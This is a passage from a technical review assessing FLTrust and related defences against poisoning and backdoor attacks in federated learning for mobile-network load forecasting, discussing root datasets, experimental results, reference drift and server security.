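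Some evidence from mobile networks suggests that data from one area may not represent another. *Machine Learning for QoS Prediction in Vehicular Communication* (2023) describes a model trained on data from a suburban region and a statistical test that monitored the incoming data. The test raised alarms in other radio environments. This shows that the inputs differed, but not that honest updates from the other areas would have pointed in a different direction.

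### Clean data left over from earlier training

An operator that has already trained a model centrally can keep some of that data as its root dataset. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested this in *Federated Art Chase* with simple sketches in ten classes. They trained an image model centrally, then had ten participants, each with a different mix of sketches, continue training its last layer. The server kept 1,000 of the original images, 100 from each class.

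The table shows how often a backdoor worked after 50 rounds.

| Malicious participants | Plain mean | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

FLTrust caused no measurable loss of accuracy on ordinary sketches and cut the success rate of a false-label attack from 12.6 to 0.8 percent, about the rate without an attack. It added 6.4 percent to the running time. When every participant was malicious, it gave almost no protection, because most of each participant's data was still clean, so its updates still resembled the server's in most respects.

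Honest and malicious participants had similar trust scores. Honest participants averaged between 0.38 and 0.43, and malicious ones between 0.16 and 0.29. Nobody scored zero, so FLTrust only reduced the attackers' weight, and with half the participants malicious, the backdoor was still slowly getting stronger when the test ended. A score of 0.4 means an angle of about 66 degrees from the reference, so even honest participants whose classes the reference covered were far from matching it. An honest participant with a less familiar kind of data could easily have scored below the average attacker.

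Perifanis and Pavlidis acknowledge that the root dataset came from the same source as the images used to measure accuracy, which favours the defence. They ran each test once, and their attackers did not adapt to FLTrust. The study therefore shows that a leftover dataset can work well when it is representative, but not how well an unrepresentative one works.

### Whether the Milan experiment tested the published rule

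The only published result for FLTrust on cellular traffic appears to be the one from Milan, and it looks very poor. The table gives the mean absolute errors that Zhang and colleagues report, again capped at 100.

| Attack | FLTrust | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.211 |
| Trim (designed against the trimmed mean) | 0.234 | 100 |
| Random (random parameters) | 0.240 | 100 |
| Zheng (reverses earlier updates) | 3.182 | 0.698 |
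| History (enlarges past parameters) | 100 | 100 |
| MPAF (enlarges a push in a fixed direction) | 100 | 100 |
| Fake traffic injection | 100 | 100 |

However, the experiment may not have used FLTrust as Cao and colleagues published it. In their background section, Zhang and colleagues correctly describe the rule as comparing each station's update with the server's update. But when they describe the experiment, they say the cosine was "between the server's current model and each BS's model" (BS stands for base station). Neither passage mentions rescaling.

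Comparing whole models would make the test nearly useless. Suppose the current model is (3, 4), an honest station moves it to (3.1, 4), and an attacker moves it in the opposite direction, to (2.9, 4). FLTrust as published compares the changes, so with a server update of (0.1, 0), the honest station scores 1 and the attacker scores 0. The cosine between the current model and each new model is about 0.9999, so comparing models would give both stations nearly the same score. It would also give a score of 1 to (3000, 4000), which points in the same direction as the current model but is a thousand times as long.

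The results fit this explanation fairly well. The Zheng attack reverses the direction of updates, which should be easiest for the published rule to catch, yet FLTrust did worse against it than the plain mean. The History attack sends past parameters multiplied by 1,000, which would point in nearly the same direction as the current model. Random parameters would be nearly at right angles to the current model and get a low score. This may be why the random-parameter attack failed, although a low score alone might not offset a thousandfold enlargement.

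Rescaling should have prevented the sudden damage from enlarged updates, as it did in Cao and colleagues' own tests. If the server's own update would move the model by 0.1, no attacker can move it by more than 0.1 in that round, before the step-size multiplier α is applied. An attacker could still cause harm over many rounds, but would need to keep getting enough trust to outweigh the honest stations.

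Mouri and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they ran MPAF against FLTrust on six datasets, accuracy fell by only about 4 to 10 percentage points. Their tasks were classification, and forecasting could be more vulnerable, but that difference is unlikely to explain a complete collapse.

Later papers do not settle the matter. The digital-twin version by Zhang and colleagues is no more independent as evidence on FLTrust than on the other rules. *Digital Network Twins for Next-generation Wireless* (2024) reports the same error without an attack as that version, 0.312, and again reports errors at the cap under attack. It adds that, among the rules it compared, MPAF harmed only the plain mean and FLTrust, as would be expected if the FLTrust implementation did not limit the length of updates.

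The row is therefore weak evidence against the published rule. The error without an attack is also hard to interpret. It was 0.242, the highest of the nine rules and 15 percent above the plain mean's error. The reference may have suited some parts of Milan badly, but the different formula could equally explain the result, and the description of the experiment doesn't give the size or origin of the server's data.

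### A separate reference for each type of cell

If one reference cannot represent every cell, the operator could keep several. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides the participants into groups with similar data and gives each group an intermediate server with its own root dataset. That server runs FLTrust within the group and sends the result to a central server, which combines the groups' results. In the two-parameter example, a stadium reference of (−0.2, 1) would give the honest stadium a score of 1 and the attacker a score of 0.

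With 100 participants in ten groups, the method improved on FLTrust by more than 50 percent on CIFAR-10 under two attacks. But on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, the differences were small, and FLTrust sometimes did better.

Their most realistic test used wildlife photographs from a semi-desert, a savanna and a grassland, with one group of cameras in each. These habitats are probably the closest existing parallel to residential, office and stadium cells. Under an attack designed against the trimmed mean, accuracy fell from 63.8 to 43.0 percent with a single reference, but only from 64.6 to 60.3 percent with three references. The plain mean did best in all three wildlife tests, including the two with attackers, so the attacks may have been too weak to show much about security.

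Using a separate reference for each group also takes more data. Rassou and Gonzalez normally gave each group 100 examples, or 1,000 across ten groups. When they split only 100 examples among the groups, accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack fell from 96.3 to 78.8 percent. An operator would therefore need a reasonable number of audited records for every type of cell, and a city may have only two or three cells of some types.

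The operator also has to assign each station's type rather than let the station choose. With one reference in the two-parameter example, an update can receive some trust if its direction falls within a 180-degree range. If a station can choose between the residential and stadium references, that range grows to about 281 of 360 degrees. An attacker who can choose its own group would pick the one whose reference suits the attack, or the smallest one. If the central server gives groups equal weight, a fake station among three stadium cells would have far more influence than one among sixty residential cells.

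Some cells will not match any trusted reference. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) scores each participant relative to the others in the round, which allows for a shared reference that fits none of them well. The method still accepted fewer honest updates when participants' data differed greatly, and the acceptance rates do not show which honest participants had their updates rejected. The paper suggests putting doubtful participants on probation instead of applying one permanent threshold. For an operator, that could mean leaving a new stadium cell's updates out of the shared model for a few weeks while a technician inspects the cell and adds some of its records to the reference.

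### Whether the server may hold data at all

Mouri and colleagues object that a root dataset breaks a basic principle of federated learning, that the server should not store any participant's data. According to Ma and colleagues, the principle exists because raw traffic data may contain sensitive information about individuals and could leak when an operator collects it centrally.

The objection is weaker than it sounds when applied to FLTrust's original design, in which the server collects its own examples. Cao and colleagues kept those examples out of the participants' training data. Mouri and colleagues themselves recommend FLTrust wherever a small trusted dataset is available.

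For load forecasting, an operator can also reply that it already holds its own cells' load logs. Unless local law or a contract restricts this, keeping a few hundred hourly totals from audited masts on a server adds little to the data it already has. The Milan experiment itself depended on records collected centrally by the operator Telecom Italia.

The reply doesn't cover personal data, such as a femtocell's hourly load, which can show when a family is at home, or a channel reading, which comes from one person's phone. If an operator leaves home femtocells out of the reference to protect privacy, the reference will represent them badly. The operator could instead ask employees to volunteer their own femtocells, much as Google had employees type on Gboard.

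The argument for holding a reference is therefore strongest within one operator, where federated learning is least necessary.

Companies have a harder time agreeing on a reference. Suppose three operators train a joint forecaster and one of them supplies the root dataset. If its audited cells are all in cities, another operator's rural cells may get low scores, and the joint model would then serve the first operator's customers best. That operator could also choose the records to get this result. If all three contribute records, each has to show its rivals, or a neutral party, where and when its network is busy. A public dataset avoids this disclosure, but the best-known one dates from 2013.

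Each operator could instead run FLTrust on its own stations with its own records and send only the combined update. The joint server would then have three updates to compare and no reference for judging them. This would protect each operator against hacked stations in its own network, but not against another operator whose reference is poor or deliberately falsified.

An equipment vendor that runs the server for several operators has no cells of its own, so it would have to build the reference from one customer's network and apply it to the others, or get permission from all of them. Stations from different makers may also measure load slightly differently. If they do, a reference from one maker's equipment would give honest stations from another maker lower scores.

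### When the reference goes out of date

A reference that was representative last year may no longer be representative. *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks* (2025) distinguishes two basic kinds of change. In the first, the inputs change but their relationship to the correct output stays the same, as when a new housing estate makes a cell busier without altering its daily pattern. In the second, the relationship changes, for example because matches now start two hours later.

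The second kind can make FLTrust keep the model from improving. Suppose the one-parameter forecaster covers only the early evening, when load used to stay level from hour to hour, so the best multiplier was 1.0. People's habits then change, load at that time now grows by 30 percent an hour, and the best multiplier is 1.3 at every cell. The root dataset still contains the old records.

When the shared value is 1.0, training on the root dataset changes nothing, so the server's update has a length of about zero and rescaling shrinks every station's update to match. If the value drifts up to 1.1, the server's update points down while all the honest updates point up, so every honest update scores zero. The shared value therefore stays near 1.0 even if a hundred honest stations all train toward 1.3. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's version of FLTrust, the server applies its own update whenever every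 score is zero, which would pull the value back to 1.0.

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly a load reference goes out of date. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) suggests that operators' data can do so within months. It tested a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model met its targets for up to five months, but its precision had fallen sharply by then, and the two standard indicators of changes in the data did not explain the drop. Customer behaviour is different from cell load, but the result is a reason not to rely only on such indicators to decide when to renew a reference.

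The standards already provide for some of the work. According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), 3GPP's framework lets a network evaluate a model's outputs in real time and retrain the model automatically when they get worse. In O-RAN, a central controller determines when a model needs retraining because its accuracy has dropped or conditions have changed.

An operator could use the same monitoring to decide when to renew the reference, but renewing it automatically would be risky. A drop in accuracy can come from changed habits or from a poisoned model, and a server that responds by taking in new records gives an attacker a chance to corrupt them. Even an audited station can record misleading data if someone generates real traffic nearby. It would be safer to renew the reference on a schedule and after known changes, such as a new cell or event venue, and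 to have a person compare the new records with traffic counts from the core network before they are used.

### Guarding the reference and the server

A corrupted reference affects every station's score, whereas a hacked station supplies only one update among many. If somebody reversed the reference in the two-parameter example to (−1, 0), the residential station and the attacker would both score 0. The stadium would score about 0.2 and get all the weight, because no other station would have a positive score. If every station scored 0 and the server applied its own update instead, it would be training on the corrupted data alone. Keeping the previous model and alerting an engineer would be safer.

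Such a drastic change would be easy to notice, because most stations would lose their trust in the same round. A subtler change might go unnoticed. For example, if an insider removed only the event hours from the stadium records, a good reference would effectively become the residential one from the start of this section, and average accuracy might barely change.

An operator could make this harder by giving two teams separate root datasets from different audited sites of the same type. If the two datasets produced updates in clearly different directions, the server would pause until somebody investigated. The operator would also need a signed record of every change to either dataset, and should not let the people who choose the data also edit the list of participating stations.

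None of this helps if an intruder controls the server, since the intruder can ignore the scores and send any model to every station. A proof of correct filtering, like the one Lesaignoux and colleagues propose, would show whether the server had applied its rule, but would not detect a false reference. For a more independent check, each station could run the new model and the previous one on its own recent log, and keep the old one if the new one was clearly worse. A hacked station could cheat on this test, but the decision would affect only its own forecasts. The test would also give an honest stadium cell some protection if the reference did not represent it.
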